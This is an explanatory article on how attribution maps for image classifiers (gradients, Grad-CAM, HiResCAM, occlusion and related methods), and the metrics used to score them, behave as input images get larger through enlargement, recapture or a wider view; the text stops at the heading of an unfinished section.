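# Does the interpretability of vision models degrade as input images grow larger?

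## What is an attribution map, and what does it mean for an image to grow?

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that takes in a picture and returns a score for each category in a fixed list. A square colour image of side L (its width in pixels) enters the network as L × L × 3 numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. The network passes these numbers through a stack of layers, and the last layer outputs one raw score per category, called a logit. A final step called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. AlexNet, the network that Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) presented in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, has 60 million parameters and sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. It outputs only the 1,000 probabilities, so a user who reads "leopard, 90%" does not learn whether the spots,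 the outline or the grass produced that number.

Attribution maps, also called saliency maps, supply part of the missing information. Abhishek and Kamath (2022), in *Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision*, define an attribution as the contribution of each input value to a chosen output. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has more than 150,000 such values, so people view the attributions as a heatmap laid over the picture. A pathologist can use the heatmap to check whether a high tumour score rests on tumour tissue, and an engineer can check whether a defect score comes from the scratch or from a shadow beside it. Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026), in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, caution that a heatmap is not a complete explanation of a network, because it shows where the influential regions are but not why they matter. According to *Faithful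 Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a good map marks all regions that substantially influence the output, and no others. A map is therefore judged by what the model uses, not by where the object is, so if a classifier recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful map marks the water.

### Three families of methods

Let x be an image and f(x) the model's score for the category of interest. Gradient-based methods ask how f would respond to a tiny change in each pixel. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a case where the answer is obvious. If the score were a weighted sum of the pixels, the size of each weight would be that pixel's importance. A deep network is not a weighted sum, but close to any one image x₀ a weighted sum approximates it, and the weights of the approximation are the derivatives:

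w = ∂f/∂x, evaluated at x₀

The map shows the absolute value of w at each pixel, taking the largest of the three colour channels. One forward and one backward pass through the network give a value for every pixel, so the method is very fast. But Eshghi and colleagues point out that a derivative measures local sensitivity, which need not equal contribution, and that it can vanish or become noisy. Two later methods try to make it more stable. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over noisy copies of the image, and Integrated Gradients adds them up along a path from a blank baseline to the real image.

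Activation-based methods build the map from an internal layer. In a convolutional network, the type that dominated image classification in the 2010s, a layer puts out a stack of feature maps A¹, A², and so on, each of them a grid of numbers that records how strongly some learned pattern occurs at each position. Class activation mapping (CAM), which *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) introduced, adds these grids together, weighted by their importance to the category. It works only for networks that average each final feature map to a single number just before classifying. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed that restriction by computing the weights from gradients:

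αₖ = average of ∂f/∂Aᵏ over all positions

map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ)

ReLU sets negative values to zero, so only evidence in favour of the category remains. The resulting map is as coarse as the layer it comes from, which has 14 × 14 values in VGG-16, a standard network of the time. To combine the map with pixel-level maps, Selvaraju and colleagues enlarge it by bilinear interpolation, which fills in smooth values between the computed ones. This step is largely responsible for the shape of the soft blobs in a typical Grad-CAM picture.

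The third approach treats the model as a sealed box. Perturbation-based methods hide a region Q of the image and record the change in the score:

Δ(Q) = f(x) − f(x without Q)

A positive value means that hiding the region lowered the score. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered portions of the input to find out which parts of a scene mattered to the classifier, a test now known as Occlusion. RISE hides many random regions at once and averages the masks, weighting each by the score it produced. LIME and KernelSHAP fit a simple additive model to the responses. All of these methods need only the model's outputs, but they require many forward passes (evaluations of the model on one image). They also require a choice of what to put in place of the hidden region. Grey, black and blur are common choices; Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia (2026),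 in *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels*, use the average colours of coarse blocks. As Abhishek and Kamath note, the result holds only for the particular region and replacement used.

The finest detail a map can show therefore depends on the pixel for gradient methods, the grid of an internal layer for Grad-CAM, and the size of the hidden region for perturbation methods. A larger image changes each of these relations at least slightly, and in different ways.

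### Stride, cell and receptive field

A convolutional layer slides a small window, or kernel, across its input and computes one number at each stop. The stride is the distance between stops. AlexNet's first layer has a window 11 pixels wide and a stride of 4 pixels. Strides multiply from layer to layer, so five layers with a stride of 2 have a combined stride of 32 input pixels. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Araujo, Norris and Sim, 2019) lists twelve networks published between 2014 and 2017, all with a combined stride of 32.

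Each position in the last feature map, a feature-map cell, thus stands for a block of 32 × 32 pixels. An image 224 pixels wide yields 7 × 7 cells. Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2019), in *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy*, report exactly this grid for ResNet-50, another standard network, and 14 × 14 cells when the input is 448 pixels wide. (The 14 × 14 map that Selvaraju and colleagues obtained from VGG-16 at the smaller size reflects a stride of 16, because they read the map before the network's last pooling step.)

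A cell draws on far more of the image than its own block, since the windows overlap and each layer widens the reach of the one before. The receptive field is the region of the input that can affect a cell at all. For a simple chain of layers its width is

r = 1 + Σ (kernel width − 1) × (product of the strides of all earlier layers)

Two layers with windows 3 pixels wide, the first with stride 2, give a receptive field 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 pixels wide. Araujo and colleagues compute widths of 195 pixels for AlexNet, 212 for VGG-16, 483 for ResNet-50 and 3,039 for Inception-ResNet-v2. These widths are fixed by the network's architecture and do not change when the input grows, as Touvron and colleagues stress. Any cell of ResNet-50 can therefore depend on all of a 224-pixel image, but on less than a quarter of the area of a 1,024-pixel one. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional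 Neural Networks* (2017) shows that, in practice, influence follows a roughly bell-shaped curve and fills only a fraction of the theoretical field.

### Why 224 pixels

The 224-pixel input size is an accident of early hardware and training practice. Krizhevsky and colleagues needed inputs of constant size, so they shrank each photograph until its shorter side measured 256 pixels and kept the central square. They then trained on random 224-pixel pieces of those squares, which was an easy way to get more training examples. Their graphics cards had only 3 gigabytes of memory each, which limited the size of the network. *Size Matters* (Richter, Byttner and colleagues, 2021) describes the widths of 224 to 299 pixels in early designs as mainly a compromise between image size and the amount of computation. Researchers developed explanation methods on the same networks and kept the same format, which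 remains the reference. Danese and colleagues still compare methods at 224 pixels before they move to larger images.

The images that people want explained are often much bigger than the standard test image. Danese and colleagues use square sections of industrial inspection photographs that reach 1,168 pixels a side in one collection and 2,992 in another, or 5 and 13 times the standard width. Their aerial images measure 4,654 to 7,297 pixels a side, and their whole-slide images, which are scanned pathology slides, measure 26,880 to 110,848. The largest is almost 500 times as wide as the standard test image and has more than five billion pixels.

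### Three meanings of "larger"

The target in an image is the object, defect or lesion that a good map should mark. In a photograph 224 pixels square, a target 40 pixels square fills 3.2% of the image. A photograph 1,024 pixels square has about 21 times as many pixels, but the effect on the target depends on how the larger image was produced.

Software may simply have enlarged the old file. The target is now 183 pixels wide, but it still fills 3.2% of the image and shows no new detail. A classifier can still gain from this enlargement, as Richter and colleagues found. They trained networks on ordinary 224-pixel images, on the same images reduced to 32 pixels, and on the reduced images enlarged back to 224. On ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, ResNet-50 reached 28% of its normal accuracy with the small images and 72% with the enlarged ones. Accuracy also recovered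 in all eight combinations of network and dataset. Too much enlargement can lower accuracy again. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-pixel pictures, ResNet-18 scored 84.6% at the original size, 92.8% at 224 pixels and 86.8% at 1,024.

A better camera could also have photographed the same scene again. The target would still be 183 pixels wide, but its pixels would carry real texture and edges. Enlargement left ResNet-50's accuracy about 28% below its normal level, which gives a rough idea of how much such detail helps a classifier. File dimensions do not show which case applies, and a blurred photograph can have many pixels but little detail. *Learning scale-variant and scale-invariant features for deep image classification* (2016) distinguishes image resolution from image scale and names optical blur as one source of variation.

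An image may also grow because the camera has taken in a wider view. The target keeps its 40 pixels while its surroundings expand, and its share of the image drops to 0.15%. Danese and colleagues test the effect of size this way, cutting smaller squares out of a large image so that the target has the same pixels in each. Richter and colleagues enlarged images in a similar way, by placing 32-pixel pictures on a black canvas 160 pixels wide. The network's layers divided the work much as they did for the bare 32-pixel pictures, and quite differently from when the pictures filled all 160 pixels. They conclude that image size matters to a classifier mainly as a stand-in for object size. But a black canvas is an easy background. A real wide view brings in other objects and textures, and a map can mistakenly put its highest value on any of them.

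| Image | New detail on target | Target width | Share of image area | Target width after shrinking to 224 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 224 px | – | 40 px | 3.2% | 40 px |
| Enlarged to 1,024 px | no | 183 px | 3.2% | 40 px |
| Recaptured at 1,024 px | yes | 183 px | 3.2% | 40 px |
| Wider view, 1,024 px | no | 40 px | 0.15% | 9 px |

### Shrinking, processing whole, cutting into tiles

The last column of the table matters because many models never receive the large image. Researchers usually shrink every image to the size used in training. Touvron and colleagues show that this standardises how large an object appears to the network, whatever the original pixel count. Shrinking loses almost no detail from the enlarged photograph, but it discards the new detail in the recaptured one. It leaves a target 9 pixels across in the wider view, and on the largest pathology slide it would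 merge about 245,000 pixels into each remaining one. An attribution map made after shrinking explains the model's response to the shrunken image. If shrinking erased a lesion, its absence from the map is not an error, because the model had no lesion to respond to.

*Multi-scale Unified Network for Image Classification* (2024) presents feeding in the image at its original size as the alternative to resizing. AlexNet cannot do this because its final layers require a fixed number of inputs, but networks that average their last feature maps can. Danese and colleagues use such networks to process whole industrial photographs at native resolution, the pixel dimensions of the original capture. With a 1,024-pixel image and a stride of 32, the grid grows from 7 × 7 to 32 × 32 cells. The 183-pixel target is then nearly six cells wide, and the 40-pixel target is just over one cell wide.

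A network can accept an image size without working well at it. Touvron and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 trained at 224 pixels on other sizes without retraining it. Accuracy rose from 77.0% at 224 pixels to 78.4% at 288, then fell to 76.6% at 448. They explain the small gain by random cropping, which makes objects look larger in training than at test time, so a somewhat larger test image corrects the mismatch. But changing the size also shifts the statistics of the averaged features away from the values on which the final layers were trained. A poor map on an oversized input may therefore result from using the model at a size it handles badly, and not from the attribution method.

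Whole slides are too big for either treatment. The slide classifier that Danese and colleagues explain cuts each slide into tiles 224 pixels wide, computes features for each tile and combines them into one score. Our 1,024-pixel image would need 25 tiles. In the wider view, a 40-pixel target at a random position falls inside a single tile about two times in three, and there it looks the same as in the original photograph. A 183-pixel target nearly always crosses a tile boundary, so no tile contains all of it.

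Image size is a separate variable from model size, though "scale" can refer to either. Of two record-holding networks from 2019 that Touvron and colleagues mention, one had 829 million parameters and trained on 224-pixel images, while the other had 66 million and trained on 600-pixel images. Studies of model size have found no reliable benefit for interpretability. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) tested nine networks with human participants and found no gain from larger models or larger training sets, and *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) reports a similar result for attribution maps. Both studies compare different networks, so they don't show what happens when the network stays the same and the image grows.

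## How is the quality of a map measured, and do the measures depend on image size?

Researchers have no correct attribution map to compare against, because the evidence that a network used lies in its internal computations. They therefore score a map against something they can observe. Localisation measures compare the map with a person's outline of the target, such as a tumour or a scratch, where the map should have its highest values. Fidelity measures record how far the model's output falls when the pixels that the map ranks highest are hidden. Either score can change when an image grows, even if the map marks the target just as well.

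A faithful map can score badly on localisation. In *SVD-Fusion CAM*, Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier that recognised three types of brain tumour in MRI slices with 97.9% accuracy, and compared its maps with outlines of the tumours. Gliomas and meningiomas fill similar shares of the image, 3.9% and 4.7% on average, but the typical map put 4.2 times as much of its score on a meningioma as a uniform map would, and only 1.7 times as much on a glioma. The researchers explain that meningiomas have sharp margins, while gliomas infiltrate the surrounding tissue and cause swelling beyond the outline. The swelling is real evidence that a classifier can use, but a map that marks it scores lower. The localisation scores cannot confirm this explanation, because a poor map would produce the same numbers.

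A map can also localise well without depending on the model. As a control, Danese and colleagues score a map that is just a soft-edged spot in the middle of every image. On ImageNet photographs with outlined objects, its highest point lies on the object 69% of the time, because photographers tend to centre their subjects. Two fidelity measures can also give conflicting results for the same map. With ResNet-50, the central spot scores worse than a random map on Deletion (.194 against .152, where lower is better) but much better on Insertion (.576 against .352, where higher is better).

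### Measures of localisation

The Pointing Game is the share of images in which the map's highest point falls on the target. The original version also accepts a point within 15 pixels of the target. Because the measure looks at a single pixel, it ignores the rest of the map. The energy-based Pointing Game (EPG) uses every positive score. If a(p) is the score at pixel p, then

EPG = (sum of positive a(p) inside the target's bounding box) / (sum of positive a(p) over the whole image)

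AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, depends only on how the map ranks the pixels. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen target pixel ranks above a randomly chosen background pixel, with ties counting half. A random map scores .5 and a perfect map scores 1. Danese and colleagues draw the background pixels from a window around the target rather than from the whole image. The window is the target's bounding box extended by 4√|T| pixels on each side, where |T| is the number of pixels in the target.

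GridPG doesn't need outlines. It combines four photographs of different categories in a 2 × 2 grid 448 pixels wide, and the score is the share of positive attribution in the quadrant that shows the explained category. A random map scores .25. The right answer is only approximate here too. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024) use similar mosaics in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* and note that the test assumes that the evidence for a category lies mainly in the photographs of that category. One of their mosaics combines Bernese Mountain Dogs with Greater Swiss Mountain Dogs, two breeds with very similar coats. Fur in the wrong quadrant could well raise the model's score for the explained breed, and a faithful map would then have to mark that fur. They also describe a stricter variant in which each quadrant has its own classification head, so that no information passes between photographs.

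### Measures of fidelity

Deletion removes pixels in the order the map ranks them, highest first, and plots the model's probability for the category against the share removed. The result is the area under this curve, which is small if the map gives its highest ranks to the pixels the model needs, because the probability then drops early. Insertion adds pixels to a blurred copy of the image in the same order, so a larger area is better. On a 224×224 image, each step usually covers 1% of the pixels, or about 502. μFidelity hides randomly selected patches and computes the rank correlation between the attribution of the hidden patches and the fall in the model's score.

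All three tests give the network images unlike any in its training data, so a drop in the output may come from the shape of the hole rather than the lost content. ROAD, a variant of Deletion, fills the hole with noisy values interpolated from its surroundings, and the choice of filling can change a conclusion. When Danese and colleagues removed one component from their method, its Deletion score on ResNet-50 improved by .012, but under ROAD the two versions scored within .001 of each other.

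### How the scores shift with size

Consider a target 64 pixels square in a view that widens from 256 to 8,192 pixels a side. The target itself does not change.

| | L = 256 | L = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|
| Target's share of the image | 1/16 | 1/16,384 |
| Expected EPG of a random map | .0625 | .00006 |
| Area within 15 px of a point, as a share of the image | 1.1% | 0.001% |
| Pixels in a 1% Deletion step | 655 | 671,089 |
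| That step as a multiple of the target's area | 0.16 | 164 |
| Expected AUROC of a random map | .5 | .5 |

The Pointing Game's 15-pixel tolerance covers 1.4% of a standard 224-pixel image but almost none of an 8,192-pixel one. This distorts comparisons between image sizes even when the scene is the same. The 40-pixel target from the earlier 224-pixel photograph becomes 183 pixels wide when a better camera recaptures the scene at 1,024 pixels. The tolerance nearly triples the area that counts as a hit in the small photograph but adds only about a third in the large one. A random point would therefore hit 9.4% of the time in the small photograph and 4.3% in the large one, although the target fills the same share of both. Danese and colleagues drop the tolerance for this reason, and because it can turn a coarse map's misses into hits.

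They also settle ties by a random draw, because a uniform map would score a perfect 1 if any tied pixel counted as a hit. This rule affects methods that score whole blocks more as images grow. In their experiments, Occlusion hides squares one seventh as wide as the image, or 1,170 pixels when the image is 8,192 pixels wide. Even if it picks the square that contains the 64-pixel target, all the pixels in that square share one value, so a random draw among them lands on the target about 0.3% of the time. A low Pointing Game score can therefore mean that a map is coarse, not that it points to the wrong place.

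Deletion fails in large images because its steps are too coarse. In an image 8,192 pixels on a side, the first 1% step hides about 671,000 pixels, while a target 64 pixels on a side has only 4,096. The target disappears in that step whether the map ranked it first or just within the top 1%. Danese and colleagues space the steps logarithmically, from 2⁻¹⁸ of the image (256 pixels at this size) to all of it, and measure the area under the curve of the model's score against the logarithm of the share hidden. They rescale the score so that the intact image counts as 1 and the fully grey one as 0. The result can exceed 1 if hiding pixels raises the model's output. For example, LIME scores 1.130 on Real-IAD, a collection of industrial inspection photographs.

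Logarithmic steps make methods comparable on the same image, but they do not make results comparable across image sizes. For example, a map might rank every target pixel first, and the model's score might stay at 1 until the last of them is removed and then drop to 0. In a 512-pixel image, the target is 2⁻⁶ of the area, so the curve stays high for 12 of the 18 doublings and the result is .67. At 8,192 pixels, the target is 2⁻¹⁴ of the area, so the curve stays high for only 4 doublings and the result is .22. The result improves threefold although the map is perfect in both cases. Danese and colleagues report Insertion and μFidelity only at 224 pixels.

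A random map has an AUROC of .5 at every image size, but a mediocre map can score higher as the background grows. Suppose a map marks a uniform blob 1,000 pixels wide around a 64-pixel target in an 8,192-pixel image. Its AUROC over the whole image is .993, because nearly all of the background lies outside the blob. The local window is nine times as wide as a square target, here 576 pixels, so it fits entirely inside the blob. The local AUROC is therefore .5, which is correct because the map cannot separate the target from its surroundings. The window would cover all of a 256-pixel image, so the correction works only in images larger than the window. False peaks outside the window also have no effect on the local score.

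On whole slides, Danese and colleagues score 224-pixel tiles instead of individual pixels. They count a tile as positive if at least half of it is tumour. A hit in the Pointing Game requires the top-ranked tile to be positive, and the AUROC uses the same labels. Of their 49 tumour slides, 4 have no positive tiles and are left out of both measures. This tends to exclude the smallest lesions, which are presumably the hardest to find.

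### Chance levels and faint backgrounds

A random map spreads its score evenly, so its EPG equals the target's share of the image. For the 64-pixel target, this chance level falls from 1/16 to 1/16,384 as the view widens. Enlarging or recapturing the image doesn't change it.

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues correct for this by dividing EPG by the target's share of the image, and call the result lift. A uniform map then scores 1 at any image size. The correction can reverse a comparison between datasets. Their method has a median EPG of 4.8% on brain tumours and 78.3% on PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of everyday photographs in which the annotated boxes fill 44% of the image on average. The median lift is 2.31 on the tumours and 1.71 on the photographs. But the maximum lift still depends on the target's share, because a perfect map scores 1 divided by that share. For a target that fills 44% of the image,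 the maximum is about 2.3. A map that puts half its score on the 64-pixel target has a lift of 8 in the 256-pixel image and 8,192 in the largest one.

EPG also depends heavily on the faint values that a map leaves in the background. Let the map be 1 on a target with share s and a constant b everywhere else. Then

EPG = s / (s + b(1 − s))

With b = .01, the target is a hundred times stronger than the background. EPG still falls from .87 at 256 pixels to .006 at 8,192, because the larger image has 1,092 times as many background pixels. AUROC is 1 at both sizes. RISE maps behave similarly, since they are averages of masks and rarely reach zero. On Real-IAD, the EPG of RISE falls from .091 at 512 pixels to .003 at 2,992, while its local AUROC never drops below .935.

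Danese and colleagues checked how much of the difference between methods comes from such backgrounds by setting all but the highest-ranked pixels of each map to zero and recomputing EPG. The table gives results for VisA, another industrial collection, and includes WaFR, the perturbation-based method they propose.

| Method | Full map | Top 10% | Top 1% | Top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | .021 | .122 | .405 | .585 |
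| LIME | .056 | .092 | .257 | .413 |
| Occlusion | .237 | .238 | .248 | .248 |
| WaFR | .648 | .648 | .649 | .658 |
| Random map | .019 | .019 | .019 | .019 |

On the full map, RISE looks no better than chance. On its top 0.1% of pixels, it has the second-highest score of the 13 perturbation-based methods compared, and its gap to WaFR shrinks from .627 to .073. Its peaks were mostly in the right place, but the background lowered its full-map score. WaFR still leads at every cut-off on both industrial collections, so its advantage does not come only from a clean background. A measure that uses a fixed percentage of pixels also depends on image size. The top 0.1% is about 1,000 pixels in a 1,024 × 1,024 image, but about 67,000 pixels in an 8,192 × 8,192 image, which is 16 times the area of the 64 × 64 target.

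The sign of the scores matters for the same reason. WaFR gives positive values only to the small regions its search has resolved and negative values to everything else, and EPG ignores negative values. Danese and colleagues rebuilt the maps with the pixels ranked in the same order but with the original mix of positive and negative values outside those regions. EPG fell from .648 to .620 on VisA and from .895 to .865 on Real-IAD. WaFR still ranked first on both, so its lead does not depend on the convention. Pointing Game, AUROC and Deletion depend only on the order of the pixels, so the sign convention does not affect them.

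### Smooth maps and large targets

A blurred map is at a disadvantage on a small target but can gain on a large one, because a broad blob overlaps a big box well regardless of how well it reflects the model's reasoning. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues measured IoU, the area shared by the annotation and the brightest part of the map, divided by the total area the two cover. On the everyday photographs, Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, reached 42.8%, while their own, more concentrated maps reached only 26.1%, despite having the higher lift. For objects that fill less than a tenth of the image, their method had the highest IoU of the methods compared, at 33.3%.

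*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, by Cedro and Chlebus, discusses the same effect for measures that add up a map's scores, such as EPG. Grad-CAM's coarse, smooth blobs fit large annotations and lack the pixel-level noise of gradients. Cedro and Chlebus doubt that coarseness is the whole explanation, because Feature Permutation, which scores patches 16 pixels wide, is also coarse but followed different trends. In their results, Grad-CAM's advantage appears to depend on the target. They use Relevance Rank Accuracy, which is the share of a map's top-ranked pixels that fall inside the annotation, counting as many pixels as the annotation contains. With a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, Grad-CAM scored .458 on photographs of cats and dogs, while the other four methods scored .356 to .372. On X-rays of collapsed lungs, where the annotated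 area averages 1.4% of the image, Grad-CAM scored .017 and the others scored .016 to .019.

Cedro and Chlebus mainly wanted to find out whether larger models give better maps. They trained or fine-tuned 11 networks with 7 to 303 million parameters on three image collections, and applied five attribution methods to each. Of 90 statistical tests of model scale, 48 found no significant difference. The largest model came first in 11, and a smaller model matched or beat it in the remaining 31. Most of the differences were small. Within one collection the target's share is the same for every network, so the chance level does not vary between the models being compared.

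Comparisons between the collections depend on how much of each image is annotated. With ResNet-18 and Integrated Gradients, Relevance Rank Accuracy was .347 on the pets, .228 on X-rays of COVID-19 infection and .029 on the collapsed lungs. A random map would score roughly the annotated share, which was .297, .181 and .014. Relative to chance, the collapsed-lung maps were the best of the three, at about twice the random score, though 97% of their top-ranked pixels still missed the target. The study's second measure, Dual-Polarity Precision, has a similar problem. It averages the share of positive scores inside the annotation and the share of negative scores outside it. Cedro and Chlebus use 0 as the baseline for methods without negative scores, such as Grad-CAM, but by their formula a uniform positive map scores half the annotated share, or .149 on the pets. Grad-CAM's scores of .155 to .225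 there are much closer to chance than a baseline of 0 suggests.

These results don't show whether image size matters, because Cedro and Chlebus resized every image to 224 × 224 pixels before giving it to a network. The target's share of the image differed between the collections, but so did the subject, the type of image and the difficulty of the task.

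## Why do class activation maps miss small objects, and does a larger image help?

A class activation map has one value per feature-map cell, and a standard 224×224-pixel image gives ResNet-50 only 49 cells. A small object covers one or two of them. A larger input adds cells, but the map becomes more precise only if the object covers more of them. That depends on whether the added pixels show the object in more detail or only show more of the scene, and on whether the image is shrunk before it reaches the network.

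### From 49 values to a heatmap

CAM works by reordering a sum. A network such as ResNet-50 averages each final feature map Aₖ over its N cells, multiplies the average by a weight wₖ that it learned for the category, and adds up the products. The order of the additions makes no difference, so

f = Σₖ wₖ (1/N) Σₚ Aₖ(p) = (1/N) Σₚ [Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(p)]

where p runs over the cells. The sum in square brackets is the class activation map. As *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* points out, the values of the map add up to the category's score (apart from constants), so each value measures how much its cell contributed.

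Grad-CAM takes its weights from gradients instead. With ResNet-50 and a 224-pixel image, a backward pass gives 49 derivatives for each of 2,048 feature maps, and the average of those 49 is the map's weight. The weighted sum of the maps has 49 values, which bilinear interpolation stretches over the image's 50,176 pixels.

The interpolation adds no information. It spreads a single bright cell into a blob 64 pixels wide, which is brightest at the cell's centre and fades outwards. Even if a target 40 pixels square is centred on that cell, 26% of the blob's score falls outside the target, so the map's EPG is .74 although the bright cell is the right one.

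### How many cells cover the target

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues use a simple count to estimate how finely a layer can locate a target. If the target fills a share ρ of the image and the layer has N cells, the target covers

n = ρN

cells. With a stride of 32, this is the target's area in input pixels divided by 1,024. The width of the image cancels out, so the count depends only on how large the target is when it enters the network. The table applies this to the 40-pixel target from the earlier examples.

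| Image | Size given to the network | Grid | Target width | Cells on target | Share of all cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 224 px | 7 × 7 | 40 px | 1.6 | 3.2% |
| Recaptured with more detail | 1,024 px | 32 × 32 | 183 px | 33 | 3.2% |
| Recaptured, then shrunk | 224 px | 7 × 7 | 40 px | 1.6 | 3.2% |
| Wider view | 1,024 px | 32 × 32 | 40 px | 1.6 | 0.15% |
| Wider view, then shrunk | 224 px | 7 × 7 | 9 px | 0.07 | 0.15% |

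Recapturing the scene with a better camera raises the number of map cells covering the target from 1.6 to 33, enough for the map to roughly follow the target's outline. Enlarging the original image also gives 33 cells, but the added pixels are only interpolated from the existing ones. Shrinking either image to 224 pixels before classification brings the number back to 1.6.

If the larger image shows a wider view, the target still covers 1.6 cells of the map. The map can mark the target as precisely in pixels as before, but about 1,022 background cells, instead of 47, could now have a higher value than the target. Suppose each background cell independently had a one in a thousand chance of exceeding the target's value. At least one would then do so in 5% of the small images and 64% of the large ones.

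The wider view also reduces the target's contribution to the classifier's score, by a factor of 21 if its activations stay the same, because average pooling divides every cell's contribution by N, the number of cells. The classifier may then rely more on the surroundings, and a faithful map would mark those rather than the target. Shrinking the wider view makes localization worse, because the target then covers less than a tenth of a cell. Even a single bright cell centred exactly on it would put 94% of that cell's score outside the target.

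A larger image therefore helps if the target becomes wider in pixels and the network processes the image whole, but it hurts if the image gains only surroundings. The benefit also has an upper limit. In a recaptured image 4,096 pixels wide, the target would be 731 pixels wide, which exceeds ResNet-50's receptive field of 483 pixels, so no cell could use information from the whole object. A ResNet-50 trained at 224 pixels also loses accuracy well before images reach 4,096 pixels.

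Early evidence that a finer grid helps came from changing the network while leaving the image unchanged. In *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, the researchers replaced the last layers of GoogLeNet, a 2014 network, with one new convolutional layer, which increased the grid from 7 × 7 to 14 × 14 cells, and retrained the network. On ImageNet, the share of images for which none of the network's top five guesses had both a correct category and a correct box fell from 49.3% to 43.0%, even though the new network was slightly worse at classification. The researchers credit the finer grid, but the two networks also differ in their layers and training. Such differences can affect the error, which was 45.3% for a version with the same 14 × 14 grid that took the maximum of each feature map instead of the average.

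### How averaging dilutes a small target

Grad-CAM's averaging can cause a separate problem in layers where the derivatives vary from cell to cell. For example, a layer might have 49 cells and two feature maps. The first map responds to a defect, and its value and derivative are both 1 in the cell that contains the defect and 0 elsewhere. The second map responds to a background texture. Its value is 1 in the other 48 cells, and its derivative is .05 everywhere.

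Grad-CAM averages the derivatives over all 49 cells, so the defect map gets a weight of about .02 (1/49) and the texture map gets .05. The finished map is brighter on the background than on the defect, even though the score is 20 times more sensitive to the defect map than to the texture map in the cell containing the defect. If a wider view expands the grid to 1,024 cells, the defect map's weight drops to about .001. If a higher-resolution camera captures the same scene in 1,024 cells, the defect fills about 21 of them and the weight stays near .02. The dilution depends on the target's share of the image, so a sharper image of the same scene doesn't reduce it.

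Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, removed the averaging. HiResCAM multiplies each derivative by the activation in the same cell and adds up the products:

map(p) = Σₖ (∂f/∂Aₖ(p)) · Aₖ(p)

In the example, the defect now scores 1 and the background .05. The formula also lets a feature count for a category in one part of the image and against it in another, whereas Grad-CAM gives the whole feature map a single weight, positive or negative. For networks in which one fully connected layer follows the last feature maps, Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM marks exactly the cells that raised the category's score. Grad-CAM doesn't have this guarantee for these networks.

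Draelos and Carin compared Grad-CAM with HiResCAM on PASCAL VOC 2012, using versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without average pooling. Grad-CAM overlapped slightly better with the outlines of the objects. With ResNet-34, its mean IoU was 31.8%, compared with 29.1% for HiResCAM. They suspect this is because Grad-CAM spreads beyond the region the network used and happens to cover more of the object. Online workers who compared 250 pairs of maps found Grad-CAM's highlights larger for most categories, but smaller for potted plants. The spreading can mislead in medical images. For some lung findings in chest CT scans, Grad-CAM marked the heart and the body wall, while HiResCAM marked the lungs.

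Despite its name, HiResCAM has the same grid as Grad-CAM. It also makes no difference at the last layer of most networks that accept large images. When average pooling directly follows the last feature maps, the derivative is the same in every cell of a feature map, so Grad-CAM loses nothing by averaging it. CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM then produce identical maps, as Draelos and Carin show for ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet. HiResCAM does help when a network's fully connected layer has separate weights for each cell, but such a network needs a fixed number of cells and cannot take a larger image without modification. Averaging therefore doesn't explain why the last-layer map of an ordinary ResNet misses small objects. It matters when a method uses an earlier layer to get a finer grid.

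### SVD-Fusion CAM

SVD-Fusion CAM, the method that Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues propose, addresses both the averaging and the coarse grid. They arrange the derivatives in a matrix G with one row per cell and one column per feature map. In this notation, Grad-CAM replaces G with

W = (1/N) **1** **1**ᵀ G

where **1** is a column of N ones. Every column of W is constant, so the averaging amounts to a projection onto a uniform spatial pattern. In the defect example, the projection keeps all of the texture map's squared derivatives but only 1/49 of the defect map's.

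The loss limits how well the map reflects the behaviour of the score. If the activations change by a small amount ΔA, the score changes by approximately ⟨G, ΔA⟩, the sum of the products of matching entries. A map built from W implies a change of ⟨W, ΔA⟩ instead, and the two differ by at most

|⟨G, ΔA⟩ − ⟨W, ΔA⟩| ≤ ‖G − W‖ · ‖ΔA‖

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. A singular value decomposition (SVD) splits G into a sum of patterns, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, from strongest to weakest. Each u describes where a pattern occurs and each v describes which feature maps take part. For any number k of patterns, keeping the strongest k makes the bound as small as possible. Grad-CAM also uses a single pattern, but it fixes u in advance as uniform. Its error therefore satisfies

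‖G − W‖ ≥ √(σ₂² + σ₃² + …)

and the right-hand side is what the best single pattern achieves. The two are equal only if the strongest spatial pattern really is uniform.

This proves an advantage over Grad-CAM but not over HiResCAM, which uses all of G and has zero error. The strongest pattern retains only 30% to 35% of the squared derivatives in the deepest layer. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues accept that dropping the rest makes the map more concentrated but less faithful. It also improved localisation on their brain scans. With one layer, the median lift over a uniform map was 2.19 for their method, 2.02 for HiResCAM and 1.65 for Grad-CAM. The three methods apparently differ because the researchers read the values before the final activation function, which makes the derivatives vary between cells. Otherwise they might be expected to agree, because the classifiers were EfficientNets, which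 normally end in average pooling.

### Adding a second layer

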